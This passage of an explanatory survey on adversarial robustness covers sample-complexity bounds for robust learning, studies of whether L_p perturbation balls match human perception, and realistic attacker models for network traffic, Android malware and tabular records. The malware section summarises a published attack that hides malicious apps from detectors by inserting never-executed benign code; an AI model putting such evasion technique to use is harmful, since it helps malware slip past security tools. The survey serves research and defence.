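**Each pattern of errors comes from few subsets.** Every classifier is right on some of the q manipulations and wrong on the others. A family with VC dimension d can't produce all 2^q such patterns when q is larger than d. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about VC dimension, it produces at most (eq/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least

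2^m / (16·(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

But RERM is robust at every example in its subset, because the realisable case guarantees that some member of the family is robust at all of them. A classifier that errs at z_i can therefore only come from a subset without example i. A pattern with q/5 errors requires the subset to omit at least q/5 particular examples, which leaves at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

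2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows much faster than the right as q increases. With d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so q must be below 60. The same calculation for larger d shows that q must be below 60d.

This argument uses the attacker's sets only to choose each z_i. Once it has fixed one manipulation per example, it needs only the ordinary VC dimension, so the size and shape of A(x) don't matter.

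Each left-out example comes from the same distribution as future instances, so the average robust error after training on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. With d = 10 and m = 60,000, this is 1%. Fewer examples may be enough, because the counting overestimates at several points. The bound is usually of no direct use for neural networks, because a network with millions of weights typically has a VC dimension far above the number of training images.

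A bound on the average error still allows large errors on some training sets. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm runs binomial bagging repeatedly, starting with the first quarter of the data and adding one example each time, then takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors. An attacker who fools the vote must fool at least half of the predictors with the same manipulation, so the robust error of the vote is at most twice the predictors' average robust error.

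*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026), which appeared slightly earlier, independently proves the same bound for the realisable case. Its algorithm uses ordinary bagging, which draws examples with replacement, and its proof is different. When no member of the family is perfect, Montasser's bound has an extra factor of log² m inside a square root, which Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid. Both papers are recent preprints, but having two separate proofs makes a mistake in the shared result less likely.

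### Fewer examples, but more computing

The bound limits the number of training examples but not the computing time. With 1,000 training examples, exact binomial bagging would run RERM on more than 10^300 subsets. In practice, a random sample of subsets is enough, and Montasser's version needs only about d* + log(1/δ) runs, which can be done in parallel. The 2019 boosting algorithm needed on the order of m^d runs.

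Montasser also proved that about d* calls to RERM can be necessary. For any number of training examples, there are families for which an algorithm that learns about the family only through RERM, and calls it at most d* − 1 times, has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. In the construction, for any d* − 1 classifiers there are two instances with opposite labels for which each classifier predicts the same label, so no combination of the classifiers can tell the two apart.

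These families have d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, so with d = 10 an algorithm needs at least 2,047 RERM runs. In ordinary learning, a vote among three classifiers is enough for the best possible rate. At least for the worst families, then, the exponential growth has moved from the number of examples to the number of RERM runs. Each run can also be slow, because even checking one neural network or tree ensemble against an attacker is computationally hard in general.

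### Some distributions still require more data

Robust learning can still take much more data than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. According to Montasser and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for instances drawn from two round, normally distributed clouds with n features. Ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples in this case, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √n/log n.

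This doesn't contradict the 2026 bound, which covers the hardest distribution for a family. Linear classifiers have VC dimension n + 1, so the bound grows in proportion to n, which is faster than √n/log n. The two clouds are easy to learn without an attacker, and the attacker takes away much of that advantage.

Some attackers can also make learning easier. Montasser and colleagues describe an attacker who can turn any instance into any other. Only a classifier that gives every instance the same label can then be robust on any instance, so in the realisable case one training example shows which label is right. One example is enough even if the family contains every possible classifier and so has infinite VC dimension.

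Hanneke and Shaeiri see a possible practical use for their method. Adversarially trained networks often do much better on their training data than on new data, and longer training can widen this gap. A vote among networks trained on random subsets of the data might reduce it, but they leave that question for future work.

### Learning from an attack program

RERM requires A(x) for every training example. A developer who can't write down these sets may still have a program that attacks classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner with access to a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labeled example, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is robust on that example or returns a manipulation that it misclassifies.

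Their simplest algorithm goes through the training examples one by one. Whenever the oracle returns a manipulation, the algorithm adds it to a list with the correct label and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes that the best learner may have to make when it sees instances one at a time and learns the correct label after each guess. For a filter with 1,024 possible thresholds, L is 10. The learner can guess the label that most of the remaining thresholds give, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If the threshold can be any real number, L is infinite, because an opponent can always present another value between those already labeled.

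In the realisable case, the algorithm needs O((L + log(1/δ))/ε) examples and at most L times as many oracle calls. Montasser and colleagues proved that a family is learnable in this way against every attacker if and only if L is finite. Filters with arbitrary real thresholds are therefore not learnable in this way, even though their VC dimension is 1. A more complicated algorithm needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on L, but its 2021 bound on oracle calls was exponential in d and d*. Montasser points out that the new bagging result reduces this bound to a polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by L.

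A developer who wants robustness against several norms can call a separate oracle for each one. But for an imperfect attack program such as PGD, Montasser and colleagues could guarantee only a low error rate against future attacks by the same, unchanged program.

### Allowing a slightly larger ball

The problem also becomes easier if the learner is compared with a weaker benchmark. In tolerant learning, the attacker has a ball of radius r, but the learner only has to do about as well as the best member of the family does against a ball of radius (1 + γ)r. For example, with r = 8/255 and γ = 0.25, the benchmark is the family's best robust accuracy at radius 10/255.

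Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, gave a simple algorithm for the case in which some member of the family is perfectly robust on the larger ball. It runs RERM once, using the larger ball. To classify an input z, it takes a majority vote of the resulting classifier's answers in a ball of radius γr around z. The vote removes isolated weak spots like those in the family with VC dimension 1, because a single wrong point has no volume.

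If the smoothed classifier errs at some z within r of x, the original classifier is wrong on more than half of the small ball around z, which lies inside the larger ball around x. Errors that fill a noticeable share of a ball are much easier to detect from training data than errors at single points.

With n features and straight-line distance, the number of examples is, up to smaller logarithmic factors,

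(d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

For CIFAR-10 images and γ = 0.1, the term n·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400, so this bound is thousands of times larger than the one for binomial bagging, which needs no tolerance. But the tolerant algorithm runs RERM only once, whereas bagging may need thousands of runs. The smoothing step can't be dropped in general, because Ashtiani and colleagues proved that even with tolerance, no proper learner can handle some families with VC dimension 1.

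## Do L_p balls contain the image changes a real attacker would make?

A proof of robustness protects a user only if its set A(x) resembles what the attacker can do. For images, an L_p ball can omit changes that keep the picture's meaning, so a classifier that is robust on the ball may still fail in use. The ball can also include changes that people notice, or that turn the picture into something else, so robustness on the whole ball may be too strict a requirement.

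The usual reason for choosing a small ball is that nobody would see the change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured attacks with L_p norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

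Suppose a 28-by-28 image shows the digit 1 as a white stroke on black, two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns one column of 20 pixels black and another white. Nobody would read the digit differently, but the perturbation has an L_0 and an L_1 size of 40, an L_2 size of √40 ≈ 6.3 and an L_∞ size of 1, the largest possible. This exceeds the usual L_∞ budget for such images, which is 0.3.

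The same is true of photographs. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the changes to two small photographs that Engstrom and colleagues had shifted and rotated slightly. A network then mistook the dog in one for a cat and the horse in the other for a truck. In each photograph, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The change had an L_2 size of at least 15.8 and an L_∞ size of at least 0.87, each about 30 times the customary CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 and 8/255.

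A larger budget can't fix this, because an L_∞ budget of 0.87 would let the attacker turn every picture into the same grey.

Training against perturbations in the usual small L_p balls doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), networks trained against L_∞ attacks still fail on small rotations and shifts.

Changes of colour and texture can also be large without looking wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes a study in which people chose between original and altered images, so a score of 50% means no preference. People chose the images from an ordinary L_∞ attack 50% of the time when the changes were at their usual small size, but only 33% of the time when they were about 0.35. Large colour changes lowered the score only from 48% to 44%, and large texture changes from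 43% to 41%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, is a small, clearly visible area of the image that the attacker fills with any pattern. A 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image changes 25 of the 1,024 pixels but can change each of them completely, so it can lie far outside the usual L_∞ and L_2 balls.

An L_0 ball that allows 25 changed pixels contains every such patch, but it also contains many other changes. The patch can go in 784 positions, while there are about 10^50 ways to choose 25 pixels. A classifier may therefore resist every patch of this size and still fail on other changes in the L_0 ball. Physical objects are harder to describe because their appearance depends on the camera and the light. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* lists stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are difficult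 even to specify mathematically.

### Noticeable changes inside the ball

Sharif and colleagues tested the opposite error on 399 people in the United States. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw versions altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw versions about as far from the originals but altered to mislead people as well as the network.

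For L_0, the images were handwritten digits. An attack program made the second group's altered versions, and a member of the research team made the third group's by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels. For L_2 and L_∞, the images came from CIFAR-10, and a program altered them for both groups, keeping the second group's structurally similar to the originals and making the third group's dissimilar. The table shows how often people chose the original image's correct label.

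| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_0, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, the distance is nearly the same in the last two columns but people's answers differ greatly, so the size of a perturbation doesn't determine what people see.

The budgets were generous, though. The L_2 distance is 12 times the customary budget of 0.5 and the L_∞ distance is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might be too small to fool people. Their L_0 result also concerns changes of the true label more than visibility, since most people would say that the edited digits really were different digits. (In a later study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), networks trained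 to resist perturbations agreed with people less often about digits altered in this way.)

Sen and colleagues asked when people first notice a change, which is closer to what "imperceptible" means. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Participants saw 299-by-299-pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. They pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original.

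Most of the changes moved a chosen set of s colour values by the same amount a, making dark values brighter and bright values darker. Such a change has an L_p size of a·s^(1/p), or a when p = ∞. Two changes with the same s and a therefore have the same size for every p. If any L_p norm described perception, people would notice two changes with the same s at the same a.

| Photograph | One change | Median a | Another change | Median a |
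|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values in random places | 62 | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | 288 red values in random places | 57.5 | all 3 colours of 96 random pixels | 31 |
| Panda | a central square, 30,603 values | 6 | the whole image, 268,203 values | 9.5 |

The first two rows contradict the predictions of every L_p norm. People noticed changes around the eyes sooner than scattered ones, and changes to all three colours of a pixel sooner than changes to red alone. In the third row, people needed a larger a to notice the change to the whole image than the change to the square. No L_p norm predicts this, since changing the whole image alters more values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda.

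In the third row, the typical participant noticed the square when its values had changed by 6 levels out of 255. That change fits within the L_∞ budget of 8/255 that Khan and Krawczyk used on large product photographs, but it exceeds the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255.

Sen and colleagues found that the L_3 norm fitted best among the measures they tried. They divided each distance by the size of the original image and looked for the measure with the smallest standard deviation across all just-noticeable images. This criterion favours measures whose values are small throughout, even if they vary a lot relative to their average, so the result is weak evidence for p = 3. The study also covers only three photographs, and its participants could return to the original whenever they liked, whereas someone inspecting images for signs of an attack often has no original to compare with.

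### Attackers who don't need a starting image

Both studies assume that the attacker wants to hide the change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that many real attackers have no such aim. Some don't even start from a particular image. They divide attackers by what they may submit:

| Class of action | Starts from a given input? | Limit on the attacker |
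|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | yes | people can't detect any change |
| Content-preserving perturbation | yes | the content stays the same, such as the same person's face |
| Non-suspicious input | no | it looks like a real input to a person |
| Content-constrained input | no | it has the required content, such as a cat, or malware that works |
| Unconstrained input | no | none |

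A small L_p ball models only the first class. For the second, they describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. Pirates crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. Viewers can see these changes but don't mind, because they want the attack to succeed. In another case, an attacker posts compromising pictures of someone on social media. The pictures have to get past a filter and still show the victim clearly, but they don't have to pass for the originals.

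An example of the third class is a recording that makes a home voice assistant unlock a door while sounding harmless to anyone in the room. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this case needs the extra assumptions that someone is listening and that the assistant does not confirm the command aloud.

The last three classes fit awkwardly into the A(x) framework. If the attacker can submit any picture of a cat, then for every cat picture x, A(x) is the set of all cat pictures. A filter that blocks all but one in a thousand cat pictures then has a robust accuracy of 0 on cats, because the attacker can always submit a picture it misses. Robust accuracy no longer distinguishes a good filter from a poor one, and the tester would learn more by measuring how long an attacker takes to find an error.

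Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers on defences have studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security problem. They direct this criticism at papers that claim to improve security, and they accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations. They describe their own scenarios as sketches, not full analyses of real systems.

### When is robustness in a small ball necessary?

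The usual reply is that robustness in a small ball is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. If invisible changes can fool a classifier, an attacker with more freedom can surely fool it too. Balls also make defences comparable. RobustBench can rank networks from many laboratories because it tests them against the same attacker. Muthukumar and colleagues, who criticise L_p balls, still call them "a natural starting point", because L_p sizes are easy to compute for any task and attack programs can project onto the balls efficiently.

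Whether robustness in the ball is necessary depends on whether the ball lies inside the real attacker's A(x). If it does, every successful attack in the ball is also a successful real attack. This requires two things:

- The attacker can deliver any perturbation in the ball to the classifier, with every pixel value exactly as planned.
- No perturbation in the ball changes the true label or breaks another rule that binds the attacker, such as staying unnoticed.

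Someone who uploads an image file meets the first condition. The second often holds approximately at small budgets. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) describes the common L_2 and L_∞ sets as nearly contained in the set of imperceptible changes. The studies by Sharif and Sen show that the second condition fails as the budget grows.

An attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign doesn't meet the first condition. They can't shift every pixel of the camera's picture by 8 levels, so a classifier could fail everywhere on the L_∞ ball and still classify the sign correctly whatever sticker they use. The ball would still allow a fair comparison between two classifiers, but against an attack this person can't make.

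### Perturbations on paper

Printing tests the first condition directly. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied four classifiers, none of them used in US elections, that decide whether a bubble on a paper ballot is filled or blank. They printed 144,000 images and compared the attacks before and after printing and scanning. Six election-security experts judged which perturbations were too faint to notice, and the main comparison uses the budgets they chose.

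L_2 and L_∞ attacks did best on the digital images. On the printed images, L_1 attacks did best against three classifiers and L_2 attacks against the fourth. Most of the differences between norms are small. For example, one classifier's robust accuracy on printed images was 50.1% under L_1, 50.3% under L_2 and 54.0% under L_∞. The reversal is clear only for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. The L_∞ attack fooled it on every digital image but no printed ones, while the L_1 attack fooled it on half of the digital images and 29% of the printed ones.

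Printing the attacked images often weakens an attack more than switching between norms does. ResNet-20, another convolutional network, had a robust accuracy of 0% under all three norms when attacked digitally, but at least 97% when the attacked images were printed, about the same as its accuracy on printed images without an attack. An attacker who had to print the images would therefore gain almost nothing from its digital failures. But a defender can't count on printing for protection, because printed attacks still fooled the classifier in the first example on about half of the images.

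The attacker chooses z from a ball around x, but the classifier receives c(z), where c stands for printing and scanning. The possible values of c(z) needn't form a ball around x. Since c also varies from one print to the next, the same z may succeed once and fail the next time, and the set A(x) doesn't represent the probability of either outcome.

It's also hard to predict which perturbations will survive printing. Kamal and colleagues used three standard measures to compare the printed perturbations with the digital ones, and none explained which attacks worked. An L_0 attack had the smallest average error after printing but was ineffective at the chosen budget. They conclude that testing such classifiers requires physical experiments.

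### Rotations, shifts and unions of sets

An obvious way to cover a missing kind of change is to write down a set for it. For small rotations and shifts,

A(x) = {x rotated by θ and shifted by (u, v) : |θ| ≤ θ_max, |u| ≤ t, |v| ≤ t}.

This set has only three adjustable numbers, however many pixels the image has. With whole degrees up to 10 in either direction and whole-pixel shifts up to 3, there are 21 × 7 × 7 = 1,029 versions of each image, and a program can try them all. (That doesn't prove anything about the angles in between.)

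The set's weakness is that it excludes almost every other change, even brightening one pixel. Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against several kinds of attack, including a more flexible spatial attack that moves different parts of the image by different small distances. The table's last column gives the share of images on which a network resists all four attacks. The L_2 budget is 1, twice the usual value.

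| Trained against | No attack | L_∞, 8/255 | L_2, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Training against the spatial attack gives hardly any protection against the L_p attacks, and L_∞ training does little against the spatial one.

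A tester can take the union or intersection of several sets, but Sharif and colleagues warn that combining measures doesn't automatically fix their flaws. A union still contains every unwanted change found in any of the sets, and an intersection still lacks every harmless change missing from any of them.

### Moving brightness instead of changing it

A Wasserstein ball treats an image's brightness as material that the attacker can move between pixels. Each move is measured by the amount of brightness multiplied by the distance it travels in pixels, and A(x) contains every image that the attacker can make from x with moves that total at most k. Pydi and Jog used the Wasserstein distance for whole populations of inputs rather than single images.

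Shifting the white stroke one pixel to the right moves 40 units of brightness by one pixel each, so the total movement, measured as brightness times distance, is 40. For a stroke half as tall, it would be 20. The total depends on how much brightness moves and how far, whereas the L_∞ size is 1 in both cases and would still be 1 if the stroke moved across the image.

The basic version of this ball doesn't allow the attacker to make the whole picture slightly brighter, because moving brightness around never changes the total. The cost also doesn't depend on what the moved pixels depict. An attacker could move one white pixel from a corner of the image to the opposite corner, where a stray dot would be easy to spot. That would have a cost of about 38, less than the cost of the harmless shift of the stroke.

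Sen and colleagues tested a simpler version of this distance, which treats each image as a histogram and moves the material along a single line, and found that it didn't match perception either. On the cat photograph, people noticed a change to a small rectangle at a much smaller distance than a change to the whole image. This is evidence against the simpler version, but not directly against the version that moves brightness across the picture.

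### Distances learned by a neural network

Another approach is to measure distance in a way that resembles human vision. Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares what happens inside it. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs from all the network's layers, rescaled so that no layer dominates merely because of its size. Then

A(x) = {z : ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖_2 ≤ k}.

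This is an L_2 ball in the network's internal values instead of pixel values. A photograph and a slightly shifted copy of it can be close in φ even if nearly all their pixels differ.

To test whether the distance matches human perception, they showed people an original and an altered image for one second each, separated by a short blank screen, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so most were paying attention. With AlexNet, an early image network, each attack's average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change. The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it doesn't show that the distance is accurate for individual images.

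Sen and colleagues found that distances inside a network don't match perception, but they measured distance only in the last hidden layer of the same network that their two attack programs had targeted. For the macaw image, just-noticeable changes from one of these attacks had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red pixels. Since the attack was designed to disturb that network's output, a large distance in its last hidden layer isn't surprising.

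Training on perceptual balls gave much broader protection than training on L_p balls. In the CIFAR-10 table, it raised accuracy against all four attacks from 1.0% to 27.8%, though the network had trained on none of them. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with a fifth attack added, the best perceptually trained network reached 32.5%, versus 12.3% for L_2 training. On CIFAR-10, however, perceptual training gave 15 points less ordinary accuracy and 20 points less L_∞ accuracy than L_∞ training.

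These networks are still far from robust within the perceptual ball itself, where the strongest attack reduced their accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet images. The balls aren't convex, so programs can only approximate the projection onto them. Visible patches may lie outside a ball that is meant to contain only changes people can't see.

A more basic problem is that the network that measures the distance can be fooled too, as Muthukumar and colleagues point out, citing a 2023 study by Ghildyal and Liu of attacks on such distances. A learned distance can therefore make the same two errors as L_p balls. Its ball contains changes that everyone would notice if an attacker can get the network to assign a small distance to two very different pictures, and it omits changes that nobody would notice if the attacker can get the network to assign a large distance to nearly identical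 ones.

Asking people directly avoids this problem. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) replaced the L_p norm with participants' judgments of which altered images looked most like the original. This produced similar-looking images that fooled even networks trained to resist L_∞ attacks. But people can answer only a few questions, while ordinary attacks and adversarial training measure distances thousands of times or more.

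### Sets that depend on the direction of the change

Muthukumar and colleagues, whose rose hip photograph showed that equally large L_∞ changes can differ completely in meaning, propose a measure that depends on direction. A change is threatening if it moves the image towards examples of another class. For each training image x̃ with a different label from x, let u be the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. The threat of a perturbation δ is

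max over x̃ of max(δ·u, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖_2).

The numerator measures how far δ moves x towards x̃, and the denominator is half the distance from x to x̃. A(x) contains all valid images x + δ whose threat is at most a chosen limit, such as 1.

Suppose there are two features, x = (0, 0), and the only example of another class is x̃ = (4, 0). The direction u is (1, 0) and half the distance from x to x̃ is 2, so the threat is δ_1/2 when δ_1 is positive and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 1, the attacker can raise the first feature by at most 2, but can lower it or change the second feature by any amount within the valid range. The set of allowed inputs therefore isn't symmetric around x. Each further example from another class adds one more flat boundary, so the set is convex and a program can project onto it exactly.

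For the rose hip, the threats were 0.82 for added noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, compared with 3.16 for the change that turned it into something else. A limit of 2 would allow the three harmless changes and exclude the harmful one, but a limit of 1 would also exclude the blur. In a larger test with 150 kinds and strengths of image corruption on 5,000 photographs, the measure separated most corruptions from changes of class, which no L_∞ limit could do.

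The measure can pass that test fairly easily, because each change of class replaced a photograph with one from another class, which is exactly the kind of change it is designed to detect. Smaller edits can be harder to detect. Suppose x is a black-and-white digit and every stored digit of another class differs from it in at least 100 pixels. Redrawing 35 pixels moves x at most 35/√100 = 3.5 towards the nearest of them, and half the distance to it is at least 5. The threat is therefore at most 0.7, so a limit of 1 allows the edit. Yet 35 pixels is about 4.5% of an MNIST image, the average size of the hand edits that made people in Sharif's study see a different digit.

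Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the measure never excludes correct behaviour in this way if it uses the true boundaries between classes. In that version, a classifier that always gives the true label is robust up to a threat of 1. Nobody knows those boundaries for photographs, so the practical version uses 50 training images from every other class and assumes that the boundary lies halfway to each image.

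They also tested ImageNet networks on the part of an L_∞ ball of radius 16/255 that satisfies their limit on threat. The best network's robust accuracy was 32% there, compared with 25% on the whole ball. Another network rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking one that rose from 5% to 13%. The true gains might be smaller, because the test ran an ordinary L_∞ attack and then moved the results into the smaller set. As with the earlier L_1 attacks that clipped their results afterwards, searching inside the set from the start might find more errors.

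## Do L_p balls describe attackers on software, network traffic, tabular records and text?

Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel to any permitted value, so they could send any valid picture in an L_p ball. Most other classifiers receive inputs derived from what the attacker edits. A malware detector receives numbers that another program computed from an app, and a network monitor receives statistics about a connection. The attacker changes these numbers by editing the app or sending different packets.

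### The ball around one network connection

Suppose an attacker's computer sends a server four packets of 40, 50, 50 and 100 bytes over two seconds, and the server replies with 600 bytes. A detector records nine features: the number of packets sent (4), their smallest, mean and largest sizes in bytes (40, 60 and 100), the total bytes sent (240), the duration in seconds (2), the bytes sent per second (120), the size of the reply in bytes (600) and the protocol number (6, which stands for TCP).

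If the detector works with the logarithms of these values, an attacker with an L_∞ budget of log 1.5 can multiply or divide each value by up to 1.5.

| Altered record | In the ball? | Can the attacker produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 packets | yes | no, packets come in whole numbers |
| Smallest packet 60 bytes, mean 45 | yes | no, the smallest can't exceed the mean |
| 6 packets, same mean and total | yes | no, 6 × 60 is 360, not 240 |
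| Protocol number 8 | yes | no, 8 is an old routing protocol that the attack can't use |
| Reply of 900 bytes, all else unchanged | yes | no, the server decides what to send back |
| Smallest packet padded to 50 bytes | yes | yes |
| Ten-second pause before the last packet | no | yes |
| The 100-byte packet split into two of 50 bytes | no | yes |

Padding one packet changes four features together: the smallest size, the mean, the total and the rate. The pause requires only time from the attacker, but it multiplies the duration by six. A budget large enough to include this change would also include many more impossible records.

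A test on this ball can therefore underestimate the detector's robustness if the detector fails only on impossible records, or overestimate it if an attacker could evade detection with a pause that the ball excludes.

### The program behind the features

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe such attackers by what they do to the real object. The objects (apps, PDFs, source code) form the problem space, and a function φ turns each object o into its features, x = φ(o). An attack is a sequence of edits T, and the classifier receives φ(T(o)). The edits must satisfy four constraints:

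- They belong to a stated list of available edits, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The altered object still does what the attacker needs, which a set of automated tests can check.
- It looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- It survives routine processing, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

The set of reachable feature lists now depends on the object as well as its features. Adding the same piece of code to two apps can change their features in different ways, even if the apps started with identical features. A function A that takes only x can't express this unless A(x) includes every feature list reachable from any object with features x.

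An attacker who has found a good perturbation δ usually can't make exactly that change. For example, calling a particular system function may require importing other code, which adds other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, written η, so the classifier receives x + δ + η. The side effects can make the app look more harmless or more suspicious, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

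If the permitted perturbations in feature space include all the realistic ones, then whenever a real attack exists, a feature-space attack does too. The converse also requires that the attacker can turn every permitted perturbation into a working object. This is nearly true for uploaded images but usually false for software.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the idea on DREBIN, a detector for malicious Android apps. DREBIN records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, and adds up their weights. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN with more evenly spread weights. Limiting the largest weight limits how much each change can achieve, so it is a sensible defence against an attacker who can change only a few yes-or-no features.

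Their program collected pieces of code from harmless apps, chosen for features that DREBIN associates with harmlessness. It inserted them into malware behind conditions that are always false but hard for an analysis tool to recognise as false. The new code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. To avoid suspicion, each piece could add at most one new permission, and none that Android classifies as dangerous.

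The attack fooled both detectors on every app that the program managed to alter, which excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed. The attacker knew everything about the detectors. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. The altered apps were tested only by installing and starting them on a simulated phone to check that they still worked.

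Fooling Sec-SVM required changing more features than fooling DREBIN did. The average was over 50, while an earlier attack on Android detectors was limited to 20. Sec-SVM is therefore the stronger defence by an L_0 measure. But inserting one piece of code can add many features, and the apps altered to fool Sec-SVM were about as normal in size and structure as those altered to fool DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with L_p perturbations overestimates the strength of Sec-SVM.

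Another defence uses the fact that this attacker only adds features. A detector is called monotonic if adding a feature can never lower its suspicion score, so the attacker can't hide detected malware from it, however many features they add. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, a 2018 study of Windows malware found that monotonic detectors raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. An attacker might also insert a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app. The monotonic detector's guarantee doesn't cover this, because it applies only to adding features to malware that is already detected.

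### Rules with prices

For records in a table, such as loan applications, the attacker's options are often simple enough to list. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) defines the attacker by a set of rewriting rules and a budget K. Each rule specifies a feature, the range in which its current value must lie, the amounts the attacker may add, and how much of the budget the rule uses. A(x) contains every record the attacker can reach from x by applying rules in any order within the budget.

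*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) gives an example with two features. One rule lets the attacker lower the first feature by up to 1 if its value is between 0 and 10, and using the rule takes 5 from the attacker's budget. A decision tree labels (6, 8) and (5, 8) differently, so a budget of 5 is enough to change the prediction. The rule doesn't let the attacker raise the feature, whatever the budget.

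In *TREANT*, each rule for a data set of credit-card customers uses 10 units of the attacker's budget. One rule raises a customer's credit limit by 20,000 Taiwan dollars, but only if the limit is below 200,000. The attacker can therefore raise a limit of 170,000 to 190,000 with 10 units and to 210,000 with 20, after which the rule no longer applies. For census records, pretending never to have married uses 1 unit, understating education by one level uses 20, adding up to $2,000 of capital gains uses 50, and adding up to four working hours a week uses 100.

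Rules can describe an L_0 attacker exactly if each feature has a rule that allows any change and uses one unit of the attacker's budget K, so that K is the number of features the attacker may change. Rules fit an L_∞ ball less well. An attacker with enough budget to change every feature once could instead apply the rule that uses the least budget repeatedly, and move one feature much further than the ball allows.

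*TREANT* is also a method for training decision trees against such attackers. At each split, it finds the training records that the attacker could push across the threshold and counts each on whichever side gives the larger error. It restricts later splits so that the attacker can't gain from changing strategy as the tree grows. Adversarial boosting adds attacked records to the training data, and robust tree training checks four typical attacks at each split. The table shows accuracy under the largest budget for each data set.

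| Data set | Always the commonest class | Robust trees | Adversarial boosting | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 75% | 74.4% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Wine quality | 63% | 56.8% | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Credit cards | 78% | 75.9% | 77.7% | 80.9% |

Calzavara and colleagues could search exhaustively for the most damaging attack because they had to check only finitely many cases for the trees. TREANT does best on every data set, but on the credit-card data it beats a classifier that ignores its input by only about three percentage points.

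The rules are also less realistic than they look, because Calzavara and colleagues chose which features to attack by studying the data, including which features mattered most for prediction. They did not measure how hard it is for someone to lie about working hours, and different values for that difficulty would give different sets and accuracies.

### A separate limit in each direction

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use a simpler set. An expert rates how hard it is to raise and to lower each feature, and converts the ratings into limits u_i and l_i:

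A(x) = {z ∈ X : x_i − l_i ≤ z_i ≤ x_i + u_i for every feature i}.

A spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than new servers, so features based on domain names get wide limits. Removing a digital signature from malware is easy, but adding one from Microsoft is not, so the limit for that feature is wide in one direction only. Rescaling the features can turn the box defined by these limits into an L_∞ ball around x only if each feature has equal limits in both directions, because otherwise x is not at the centre of the box.

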